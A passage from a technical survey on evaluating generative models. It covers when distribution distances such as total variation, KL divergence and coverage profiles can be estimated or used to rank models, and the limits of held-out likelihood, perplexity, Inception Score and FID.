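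An integral probability metric is estimable if this dimension is finite at every scale, but the required sample can still be very large. In a d-dimensional unit cube, the same construction gives at least 11^d points. The Wasserstein distance is therefore estimable there in principle, but the required sample grows exponentially with d, as the distance's slow convergence rate implies. For the maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, the dimension at γ = 0.1 is at most 400 for every d, which makes it much easier to estimate.

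Aiyer and colleagues also show that there is no general limit on how many samples an estimable metric can require. They divide the possible outcomes into blocks and restrict the tests on block k to the values 0 and 1/k. At any fixed scale, only finitely many blocks matter, so the metric is estimable. But the blocks can grow arbitrarily fast, and so can the sample needed for each further gain in accuracy.

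### Choosing within a factor of 3

The total variation distance uses all yes-or-no tests. Estimating it takes a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of possible outcomes, as Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019) explain in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, so with infinitely many outcomes no finite sample is enough. Yet an evaluator can still rank two models by it within a factor of 3, using a method that Yatracos published in 1985:

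1. Let A be the set of images to which q₁ gives more probability than q₂ does.
2. Compute q₁(A) and q₂(A), the probability that each model gives to A. Sampling from the models is enough for this.
3. Measure the share of held-out images that fall in A, and choose the model whose probability for A is closer to that share.

The method works because A is the event on which the two models differ most, so TV(q₁, q₂) = q₁(A) − q₂(A). Suppose the evaluator chooses q₁, and ignore sampling error. Then p(A) is at least as close to q₁(A) as to q₂(A), so the gap between q₁(A) and q₂(A) is at most twice the gap between p(A) and q₂(A). That second gap is at most TV(p, q₂). Therefore

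TV(p, q₁) ≤ TV(p, q₂) + TV(q₂, q₁) ≤ 3 × TV(p, q₂).

The evaluator has to estimate only one proportion. With 10,000 held-out images, the standard error of that estimate is at most half a percentage point, regardless of the data's dimension. The sample needed to compare several models grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, according to *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026).

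This method even distinguishes the perfect model from the resampler. In that comparison, A is the training set. The resampler assigns it probability 1, the perfect model assigns it almost 0, and no held-out image falls in it, so the evaluator correctly chooses the perfect model. The evaluator rejects the noisy copier for the same reason if its noise is slight. In that case, A consists of tiny regions around the training examples.

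The method would also rank a model that generates pure noise above the resampler. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because both models are at a distance of almost 1 from p. Once the better model's distance exceeds 1/3, the guarantee's factor of 3 permits either choice. High-dimensional models easily exceed that distance, so the guarantee is informative only for nearly perfect models. For example, if p is a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates and a model shifts each coordinate's mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total variation distance is 0.994.

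The method also requires knowing which model gives a particular image higher probability. Kale and colleagues point out that this is possible when both densities are known up to the same unknown factor. It is not possible for GANs, which give no likelihood.

### Why no method does better than 3

Bousquet and colleagues proved that a method that must choose one of the two models cannot guarantee a factor below 3 for total variation. Kale and colleagues note that a revised proof corrects a gap in the original. The following example uses Bousquet and colleagues' construction.

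Imagine a huge number of blocks with 11 outcomes each, half of them "left" blocks and half "right" blocks. Model q₁ gives weight 0.9 to each outcome in a left block and 1.1 to each outcome in a right block. Model q₂ does the reverse. Dividing by the total weight turns these weights into probabilities. The truth has one of two forms:

- **Near q₁:** start from q₁, raise one secret outcome in each left block to weight 2, and lower one secret outcome in each right block to 0.
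- **Near q₂:** start from q₂ and make the same changes with left and right exchanged.

Either way, every block has a total weight of 11. If the secret outcomes are random, a single sample from a block is equally likely to be any of its 11 outcomes under either form of the truth. The evaluator learns something only when two samples land in the same block, which takes about as many samples as the square root of the number of blocks. With 600 million blocks, any evaluator who has 10,000 samples chooses the wrong model at least a third of the time for some version of the truth. These blocks contain 6.6 billion outcomes, about a tenth of the number of 6 by 6 images whose pixels are each black or white.

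If the true distribution is near q₁, its total variation distance is 0.05 to q₁ and 0.132 to q₂, so choosing q₂ makes the distance about 2.6 times as large. Larger blocks with weights closer to 1 bring this factor arbitrarily close to 3.

An evaluator who doesn't have to choose one of the candidates can improve on the factor of 3. Bousquet and colleagues showed how to build a new distribution whose distance from p is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus ε. Kale and colleagues achieved this with a sample of the same order as the factor-3 method requires. But someone deciding which of two trained models to release has to choose one of them, and *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (2026) confirms that 3 is the best possible factor for that choice when the sample size cannot depend on the number of outcomes.

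Aiyer and colleagues extended this result from total variation to every class of yes-or-no tests with infinite VC dimension. For tests with values between 0 and 1, they showed that a factor of 3 is achievable but could not show that it is optimal. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, May 2026) closed this gap by proving that every integral probability metric with bounded tests is either estimable or weakly evaluable with an optimal factor of exactly 3. Strong evaluability and estimability are therefore equivalent for these metrics.

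The proof embeds the total variation problem in the other metric. If the fat-shattering dimension is infinite at some scale, there are arbitrarily large sets of points on which the tests can be high or low in any combination. The proof uses many small batches drawn from such a set and treats each batch as a single outcome. For distributions made from these batches, the metric is almost exactly a constant times the total variation distance, so the block construction also works for this metric. Earlier bounds on this comparison were too loose to establish a factor of 3, because they could be off by a factor of 2.

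### Rare outcomes and the KL divergence

For the KL divergence, no factor is enough. The proof by Aiyer and colleagues needs only three outcomes, one common and two rare:

| | Common outcome | Rare outcome 1 | Rare outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model q₁ | 1 − η − η exp(−M) | η exp(−M) | η |
| Model q₂ | 1 − η − η exp(−M) | η | η exp(−M) |

The models agree on the common outcome and swap the probabilities of the rare ones. Suppose p is equal to one of the models, so that the right choice has a divergence of zero. The divergence of the wrong choice is

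η M (1 − exp(−M)).

If η is one in a million and M is 10 million, this is about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). But 10,000 held-out points have only about a 1% chance of including a rare outcome. Otherwise they contain only the common outcome, which has the same probability under both models, so the evaluator can only guess which model is better.

A larger held-out set doesn't solve the problem, because for any number n of held-out points, setting η to 1/(100n) and M to 1,000n again gives about 10 nats and a 1% chance of seeing a rare outcome. Allowing a factor c doesn't help either, because c times zero is zero. By contrast, the total variation distance between the two models is about one in a million, so either choice is acceptable under that measure.

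The same example rules out the Rényi divergences of order α > 1, a family that approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1:

R_α(p, q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α).

Higher orders are even more sensitive to rare outcomes. At α = 2, with η still one in a million, an M of only 24 gives a divergence of 10 nats. Sensitivity to rare outcomes can also make held-out likelihood, which language-model developers usually report as perplexity, unreliable for ranking models.

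### Truncating the measure

An obvious repair is to limit how much any one outcome can contribute. The coverage profile, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Coverage Principle*, does this by counting only whether the model's probability is too low by a factor of N or more:

Cov_N(p, q) = probability, for x drawn from p, that p(x)/q(x) ≥ N.

Chen and colleagues designed the profile for language models that make N attempts at a problem and keep the best answer. If the model gives a good answer less than 1/N of its proper probability, the model will often miss it in N attempts. The profile lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. In the three-outcome example, the wrong model scores about one in a million, so the rare outcomes no longer matter.

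But the cutoff at N causes a new problem. Suppose N is 2 and there are only two outcomes, A and B. Model q₁ gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and model q₂ gives them 0.95 and 0.05.

| True probabilities of A and B | Coverage profile of q₁ | Coverage profile of q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.899999 and 0.100001 | 0 | 0.100001 |

In the first row, q₁ gives A exactly half its true probability, so A counts against q₁. In the second row, A's true probability is slightly less than twice what q₁ gives it, so A no longer counts. This changes which model ranks better, even though 10,000 samples are not enough to distinguish the two true distributions. Neither outcome is rare. Aiyer and colleagues use this construction to prove that the coverage profile is not weakly evaluable for any N of 2 or more.

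Two added assumptions restore strong evaluability. For both models, the ratio p(x)/q(x) must differ from N by at least some margin at every possible outcome, and p must give every possible outcome at least some minimum probability. If N is 2, the margin is 0.5 and the minimum probability is 0.1, the resulting bound requires about 5,000 held-out points for a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%.

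The second assumption is unrealistic for images. With 10^50 possible images, at least one has a probability of 10^−50 or less, and the bound then requires more than 10^50 held-out images. The method compares each outcome's frequency in the held-out set with the model's probability, so every outcome has to appear in that set many times.

Chen and colleagues avoid both assumptions by relaxing the comparison. Their tournament compares each model with every rival and counts the held-out points to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the model whose highest count is lowest. With N = 100, one version of their guarantee bounds the winner's coverage profile at a threshold of 1,000 by a constant times the sum of 0.1, the best candidate's profile at a threshold of 10, and a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows. Because the thresholds differ, a tiny change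 in p near a single cutoff can no longer reverse the result.

Another way to truncate the KL divergence is to leave out up to a fixed share of the true probability, choosing what to leave out so that the result is as small as possible. Aiyer and colleagues proved that this version is not strongly evaluable, but it is still an open question whether it is weakly evaluable.

### The number of possible images

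Total variation can be estimated when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as it is for digital images. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* notes that with N possible outcomes, a sample of order N/ε² is enough to estimate any integral probability metric with bounded tests. Learning p itself to within a total variation distance of ε takes at least that order of samples, according to *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025).

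For images, N grows exponentially with the ambient dimension. Even if every pixel is only black or white, each additional pixel doubles N. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, have 2^784 possible values, or about 10^236, so an error of 0.1 would require a sample of order 10^238.

Ranking takes fewer samples, but still too many if the guaranteed factor for total variation must be below 3. That guarantee requires at least on the order of √N samples, or about 10^118 for these images. A factor of exactly 3 requires only about 1/ε² samples, regardless of N. How the required number of samples grows as the factor falls from 3 to 1 is an open question.

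### Do trained models resemble the worst cases?

Real models may never give any outcome a probability as low as exp(−10,000,000), and a developer can guarantee this by making a model output uniform noise 1% of the time. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so such a model gives every image a log probability of at least −17,039. An outcome with a true probability of one in a million then adds at most 0.017 nats to the KL divergence.

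The KL divergence is strongly evaluable when both models' probabilities have a floor, because log probability is then a bounded test function. The difference between two models' divergences is the difference between their average log probabilities on true data, since the term that involves only p cancels. But the bound is proportional to the ambient dimension and very loose. In the worst case, the standard error of the difference is 170 nats with 10,000 held-out images. The error is probably much smaller for trained models, and researchers can check this to some extent by measuring how much log probabilities vary across the held-out set. That check can't rule out a rare kind of image that the held-out set lacks.

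Models often give zero probability to events that can occur. Chen and colleagues consider a model that learns the probability of a single event by counting how often it occurs. If the true probability is 1 in 20,000, there is a 61% chance that 10,000 training examples will not include the event. In that case, the model gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. A held-out set of the same size is equally likely to miss the event.

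The evidence on the coverage profile favors the objection. In the same example, the model's coverage profile is small even when its KL divergence is infinite, because the missing event is rare. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for models trained by maximum likelihood, assuming that p belongs to the class of distributions the model can represent. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task with a known data distribution. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. In one experiment, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and the tournament picked checkpoints that solved more problems in repeated attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. So an evaluator can sometimes choose well in practice using a measure that is not evaluable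 in the worst case.

The factor-3 construction doesn't need extreme probabilities. It only requires the true distribution to vary irregularly among outcomes that both models treat alike. The distribution of real images may not vary this way, in which case a more precise ranking might be possible. But the evaluator would have to assume this regularity, because the secret outcomes can't be detected from a held-out set in which no two samples share a block. A floor on a model's probabilities is easier to justify because it concerns only q, which the developer controls.

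## Likelihood on held-out data

The most direct way to check a model that assigns probabilities is to measure how much probability it gives to the held-out set. This is the usual way to compare models by KL divergence, although no finite held-out set makes that comparison reliable in every case.

### Log-likelihood, bits per dimension and perplexity

The average log-likelihood of a model q on held-out points x₁, …, xₙ is

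(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ).

Its negative is the log-loss, for which lower is better. Averaged over p instead of a sample, the log-loss has two parts:

average of −log q(x) under p = H(p) + KL(p, q).

H(p), the entropy of the data, is the average of −log p(x). In the earlier example with three pictures, whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.943 nats. The model that learned 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 has an expected log-loss of 1.092 nats, and the difference of 0.149 nats is its KL divergence.

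The entropy of the data is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's log-loss from another's on the same data. But nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so a single log-loss doesn't show how far a model is from the best possible score. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports a log-loss of 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Apart from sampling error, this means the entropy is at most 2.50, but it could be 2.4 or 1.5.

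Bits per dimension, the usual unit for images, is the log-loss in base 2 divided by the ambient dimension. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-loss of 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits, or about 6,400 nats. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible pixel values scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. Theis and colleagues explain that the log-loss in bits is also the average file size an ideal lossless compressor would produce using the model's probabilities.

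Language-model developers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text the same way. For example, two models might each have a total log-loss of 800 nats on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are about 25 and 55.

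### How models compute or bound the likelihood

Autoregressive models and normalizing flows give exact likelihoods. For a flow, the formula is

log q(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where f maps an image back to its random vector, p_z is the density of those vectors, and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the volume around x.

This formula gives a density, which causes a problem because pixel values are whole numbers. A model can put a narrow spike at each whole number and reach an arbitrarily high density, even on held-out images. Researchers prevent this by dequantization, which adds uniform noise u between 0 and 1 to each pixel value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log density then cannot exceed the log probability of the original image:

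average of log q(x + u) over u ≤ log Q(x),

where Q(x) is the total probability that the model puts in the unit cube of noisy versions of x.

Variational autoencoders give a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A second network, the encoder, estimates which random vectors could have produced an image. The bound falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the encoder's estimate and the correct distribution over those vectors. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) write in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that this gap can be large. They also explain that GANs cannot use likelihood at all, because a GAN typically has far fewer random inputs than its images have values. Its output therefore lies on a thin surface, and almost every real image has a density of zero.

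Diffusion models bound the log-loss by a weighted sum of the denoiser's errors at all noise levels. Shen and colleagues describe two errors that this introduces. The calculation becomes unstable as the noise approaches zero, so practical models start at a small positive noise level and learn the distribution of slightly noisy images, but are evaluated on clean ones. Training also adds Gaussian noise to each pixel value, whereas evaluation adds uniform noise. Their method uses matching noise in both stages and a tighter bound.

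A loose lower bound on the likelihood makes a model look worse than it is. A flow with an exact density can therefore outrank a better variational autoencoder, and small differences in reported likelihood between model families are weak evidence that one model is better.

### Exposing memorization

Held-out likelihood distinguishes the perfect model from the resampler. The resampler assigns zero probability to every image outside its training set, so its log-loss is infinite if the held-out data contains even one such image. Duarte and colleagues note that the resampler has the highest possible likelihood on the training data and the lowest on the held-out data.

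The noisy copier also does badly. Suppose p is the standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, and the copier stores 50,000 examples and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. A new point is about 75 from its nearest stored example, or 750 standard deviations of the noise. The copier's log-loss is about 277,000 nats, while the perfect model's is about 4,400. Measured distances between samples don't show this difference, but likelihood does because it is computed from the model's own probabilities.

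Average log density can also be measured precisely. In the same example, the perfect model's log density has a standard deviation of 39 nats across points, so 10,000 held-out points are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.4 nats.

Less extreme overfitting shows up as a gap between training and held-out loss. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10. Its log-loss was 3.386 bits per dimension on the training images and 3.464 on the test images, a gap of about 166 nats per image. The lowest achievable loss depends on the unknown entropy of the data, but this entropy cancels in the gap, so the gap has a known baseline of zero. A small gap does not show that q is close to p, however, because a model that outputs uniform noise has no gap.

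### Likelihood and the quality of samples

A model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce almost nothing but noise. Theis and colleagues take the argument from van den Oord and Dambre. Start with a good model q and build a new one that draws from q 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. Its probability for any image x is at least 0.01 q(x), so

log [0.01 q(x) + 0.99 noise(x)] ≥ log q(x) − log 100.

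The new model's log-likelihood is lower than q's by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever the dimension. If q has a log-loss of 3 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, which is about 6,400 nats per image, the new model's log-loss is at most 3.002 bits per dimension. Yet the total variation distance between the two models is close to 0.99.

Likelihood still ranks these two models correctly. The original's log-likelihood is 4.6 nats higher on practically every held-out image, so even a small held-out set is enough to rank them. The ranking is misleading for a third model that produces convincing images but scores 3.01, because likelihood places it below the model that outputs noise 99% of the time.

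One defense of likelihood is that some applications don't depend on samples. The mixture is useless for generating images, but it can still be used to fill in missing pixels. Real images are more probable under q than under noise by more than 10,000 nats at these scores, so the mixture's predictions come almost entirely from q. Theis and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model on the task for which it is intended.

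Conversely, a model can produce good samples but have a poor likelihood. If the noisy copier adds too little noise to notice, every image looks real, but its held-out likelihood is terrible. A mixture that draws 1% of its images from a good model and copies the other 99% has a held-out log-likelihood at most 4.6 nats per image below the good model's, so a good held-out likelihood does not rule out copying.

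These mixtures are artificial, and higher likelihood might go with better samples in trained models. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhard and colleagues (2013), in which models with higher likelihoods produced samples that more often fooled human observers. But the images were small patches, and all the models had been trained to minimize the KL divergence.

Evidence from diffusion models is less favorable to likelihood. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images in a feature space. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of ensembles of diffusion models, found that combining models did little to improve scores such as FID. It also found that FID did not predictably follow the training loss, which is closely tied to likelihood, either during training or when the researchers added noise to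 the models' outputs.

*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) examines diffusion models that generate compressed versions of images, which a decoder then expands. Across different compression networks, the diffusion loss correlated only moderately or weakly with the FID of the final images. This is less surprising because each network defines its own space, so the losses do not measure the likelihood of the same data.

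Shen and colleagues suggest that the link is weak because likelihood depends heavily on exact pixel values, while common image-quality scores emphasize coarse patterns and overall consistency. High likelihood and good image quality are still compatible to some extent. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) combines two pretrained models, with a threshold that controls the balance between likelihood and image quality. On CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, a suitable threshold gave better likelihood and better image quality than either original model.

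### Estimating likelihood from samples

Researchers long used the Parzen-window method to evaluate GANs and other models without a usable likelihood. The method draws samples from the model, often 10,000, places a Gaussian on each, and computes the likelihood of the held-out data under the resulting kernel density estimate. This likelihood depends on how close the held-out points are to the model's samples, so the method has the same problem with distances in high dimensions.

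Theis and colleagues tested the method on a Gaussian distribution fitted to image patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, where they could compute the true likelihood. Even a very large number of samples gave an estimate far from the true value.

The rankings were also wrong. On MNIST, training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats. Theis and colleagues then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to find 10,000 cluster centers in the training set, and built a model that returns these centers at random. It scored 313 nats, more than any other model in the comparison, although its true log-likelihood is minus infinity.

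Cluster centers score well because they are averages, which tend to lie closer to new points than other samples do. The Parzen estimate is higher when samples are closer to new points, just as the Wasserstein distance gives a better score to the gray image than to a million real examples.

Annealed importance sampling gives a better estimate for models with a decoder or generator. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a finding that it is two orders of magnitude more accurate than the Parzen method. It starts with random input vectors and gradually moves them toward ones that could have produced the image, keeping track of how probable such vectors are. For a GAN, evaluators must still assume some noise around each output, because the density is otherwise zero almost everywhere.

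### High density and typical samples

The point with the highest density may be one that the model never produces. For a standard Gaussian with d coordinates,

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. A typical sample has a squared length of about d, so its log density is d/2 lower than at the origin, which is 1,536 nats for d = 3,072. In that case, the length of a sample is about 55, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and the probability of a length less than half that is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

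Probability is density times volume, and the volume of a ball of radius r grows like r^3072. The region near zero is so small that it has almost no probability, despite its enormous density. Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which here is a thin shell where −log p(x) is close to the entropy.

A point can therefore have a high density and still be nothing like the model's samples. Data from a different distribution can also have a higher average density than the model's own samples. If every coordinate of the data has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the average log density under the standard Gaussian rises by 1,152 nats.

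### The out-of-distribution paradox

The same thing happens with trained models and real images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then applied it to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The log-loss was 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.389 on SVHN, so the log density of SVHN images was about 2,300 nats higher on average. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) describes an experiment in which Glow gave the SVHN image the higher density in about 94% of pairs.

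Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of data sets. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than SVHN images.

A model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 without any error in the model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) builds on an argument by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The model's log-loss on SVHN is the entropy of SVHN plus the KL divergence from SVHN to the model. House numbers are simple images with low entropy, so this sum can be lower than the entropy of CIFAR-10 even when the KL divergence is large.

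Published scores show that the CIFAR-10 model is a poor model of SVHN, even though it gives SVHN images high densities. A Glow model trained on SVHN reached 2.057 bits per dimension on that dataset, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about that. The KL divergence from SVHN to the CIFAR-10 model must then be at least about 0.33 bits per dimension, or 700 nats per image.

Kim and Yoon tested the explanation by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. When the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, the order reversed almost completely. Earlier work found that reducing images to a constant color can make the paradox worse, so damage to the images' content cannot fully explain the reversal.

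Other explanations concern where the data lie. Nalisnick and colleagues studied flows that stretch volume by the same factor everywhere. They explained the difference in likelihood by the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model's log density, much as in the Gaussian example with the smaller standard deviation. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains the difference by intrinsic dimension. If the model's density is high only in a very thin region around simple images, that region contains little probability, so the model almost never generates such images. A detector that combined likelihood with an estimate of intrinsic dimension did much better than likelihood alone.

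These accounts are fairly compatible, but others disagree about whether the model is at fault. According to Kim and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues attribute the paradox to errors in the learned density, and Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to flows learning local pixel correlations instead of the content of images. Le Lan and Dinh showed that even a perfect model can fail because density depends on how the data are represented. For example, measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale stretches some regions and compresses others, which can change which of two images has the higher density.

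Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a similar pattern within a single data set. They ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density and compared the ranking with how well each image compresses as a JPEG file. The rank correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT, both autoregressive models, and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then retrained some models on only the lowest-density image in the training set. The new rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT and 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow.

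The preference for simple images can therefore arise even without many of them in the training set. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know its cause. DINOv2, which is not a generative model, was an exception on CIFAR-10, and they suspect this was because of the images' low resolution.

The paradox is much rarer in data with fewer dimensions. Kim and colleagues trained flows on 47 tabular data sets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Likelihood detected unusual rows better on average than any of 13 other methods. They attribute the difference from images to lower dimension and weaker correlations between columns. However, they count a failure as paradoxical only if most other methods do clearly better. In one data set, unusual rows tended to have higher likelihoods than normal ones, but this did not count because many other methods also failed.

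The paradox matters less for evaluating generalization than it may seem, because the KL divergence averages only over true data. A CIFAR-10 model's density on house numbers therefore does not affect its score. But much of the score reflects how simple the images are, so likelihoods are comparable only between models tested on the same images.

### Data on a lower-dimensional surface

Density causes a more basic problem if the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface. Suppose all the data lie on a line in a plane, and a model spreads its probability in a band around that line. Halving the width of the band doubles the density on the line, so the likelihood of both training and held-out data grows without limit as the band narrows.

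The effect is very large in high dimensions. With 3,072 values per image and an intrinsic dimension of 26, the band can shrink in 3,046 directions. Halving its width in all of them adds 3,046 × log 2, or about 2,100 nats. The earlier model that makes 90% of its animal pictures cats instead of 50%, but is otherwise perfect, loses only 0.51 nats on average, and a slightly narrower band more than makes up for this loss.

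Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. Under mild conditions, for any distribution on the surface, however wrong its proportions, some sequence of models approaches that distribution while the models' likelihood goes to infinity. Held-out data lie on the same surface, so held-out likelihood cannot detect the problem. The researchers also cite evidence that gradient-based training does not reliably avoid manifold overfitting.

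They prove that the instability remains even when a model learns the right distribution by some other method. As a full-dimensional model approaches p, its density must become arbitrarily large near the surface and fall toward zero away from it. Changing the training objective therefore cannot give both an accurate model and stable likelihoods. They recommend sample-based measures instead.

For ordinary digital images, dequantization prevents the log-likelihood from growing without bound, because the average log density of an image's noisy versions cannot exceed the log of the image's probability, which is at most zero. The problem is more serious for continuous data, such as scientific measurements or the compressed image representations used by many diffusion models. It does not arise for text, which is discrete.

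### When perplexity ranks models correctly

Language models have exact likelihoods and no problem with surfaces, but perplexity can still rank them badly. Aiyer and colleagues proved that it cannot rank models by total variation distance within any constant factor. Their construction uses three outcomes. With specific numbers, it looks like this:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Total variation distance from p | Expected log-loss |
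|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth p | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Model q₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Model q₂ | nearly 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0.1 | 2.23 |

Model q₁ produces C half the time, although C never occurs in the real data. Model q₂ almost never produces B, which is a smaller mistake. Yet q₁ has the better perplexity, and more held-out data only makes this ranking more certain. With other values in the same construction, q₁ can be worse than q₂ by any factor.

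Perplexity penalizes q₁ only indirectly, because the probability it assigns to C is missing from A. It penalizes q₂ much more because q₂ gives B so little probability. Yatracos's method would get this comparison right. It measures how often the held-out data fall in B or C, which is 10% of the time. Model q₁ assigns 60% probability to that region and q₂ almost 0%, so the method chooses q₂.

Perplexity works when at least one model is already very good. Suppose that for every outcome x, one of the models satisfies

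(1 − Δ) p(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ (1 + Δ) p(x),

with Δ at most of order ε². Aiyer and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² held-out points are then enough for perplexity to choose a model within total variation distance ε of p. The good model's log-loss is almost the same as that of p itself, and a model farther than ε from p is very unlikely to match it by luck.

They see this as some support for using perplexity in practice, but the condition is so strict that real language models are unlikely to meet it. For ε = 0.1, Δ is of order 0.01, so the model must assign every possible document almost exactly its true probability. In a document of 1,000 tokens, errors of 0.001% per token already add up to 1% if they are all in the same direction.

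Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study a different question, whether low perplexity implies correct predictions. They prove that if a certain kind of Transformer predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, it predicts another sequence incorrectly even though that sequence has very low perplexity. The proof does not show that such sequences are common.

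They also show that perplexity may not select the more accurate of two models. Suppose each token has two possible values. One model is right 90% of the time and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.90, for a perplexity of 1.38. Another is right 92% of the time but always gives its prediction a probability of 0.99, for a perplexity of 1.46. The second model is better for someone who only uses the top prediction, but it is overconfident as an estimate of p, so its higher perplexity is reasonable.

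Aiyer and colleagues also cite growing evidence that good perplexity may not go with good performance on practical tasks. The argument about noisy images suggests how large the discrepancy could be. If a language model with a perplexity of 10 on 1,000-token documents began writing nonsense half the time, it would still assign each real document half its previous probability. That would add 0.69 nats to the log-loss of the whole document and raise the perplexity only to about 10.007, although anyone who read 20 of the model's outputs would notice the problem.

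## Scores computed from image features: Inception Score, FID and KID

The most common scores for image generators require only samples, not likelihoods. They map real and generated images into the feature space of a pretrained network and compare a few simple statistics there. A few statistics are much easier to estimate than a whole distribution, so the number of samples required stays manageable. However, models with very different distributions can get the same score.

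### Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016 as an alternative to human raters, according to *APEX* (2026). It uses Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, which gives each image x a probability c(y | x) of belonging to each of 1,000 categories y. If c(y) is the average of these probabilities over all generated images, the score is

IS = exp(average of KL(c(y | x), c(y)) over generated images x).

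The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many categories. Suppose the only categories are cats and dogs, and half of the generated images get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other half get 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each category, so each image's KL divergence from the average is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368, and the score is exp(0.368) = 1.44. If the classifier were completely confident about every image, the score would be 2.

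The one-image model scores 1, the lowest possible, because c(y | x) always equals c(y). But a model that stores one clear picture for each of the 1,000 categories scores close to the maximum of 1,000, although it covers almost none of the data.

The Inception Score's formula doesn't use real images, so a high score does not mean that q is close to p. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232 for real, held-out images from the ImageNet validation set and 399 for one of its generators.

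### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does use real images. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pass each image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final classification.
2. Compute the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers, separately for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g).
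3. Compute

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. The result is the Wasserstein distance, in its version with squared distances, between two Gaussians that have these means and covariances.

With a single feature, the second term is σ_r² + σ_g² − 2σ_rσ_g, so the formula becomes

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

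The average squared distance needed to turn one Gaussian into the other is smallest when each point z standard deviations above the first mean moves to z standard deviations above the second. The point then moves by (μ_g − μ_r) + z(σ_g − σ_r). Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance is the formula above. If a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in real images, and mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 in generated ones, the FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

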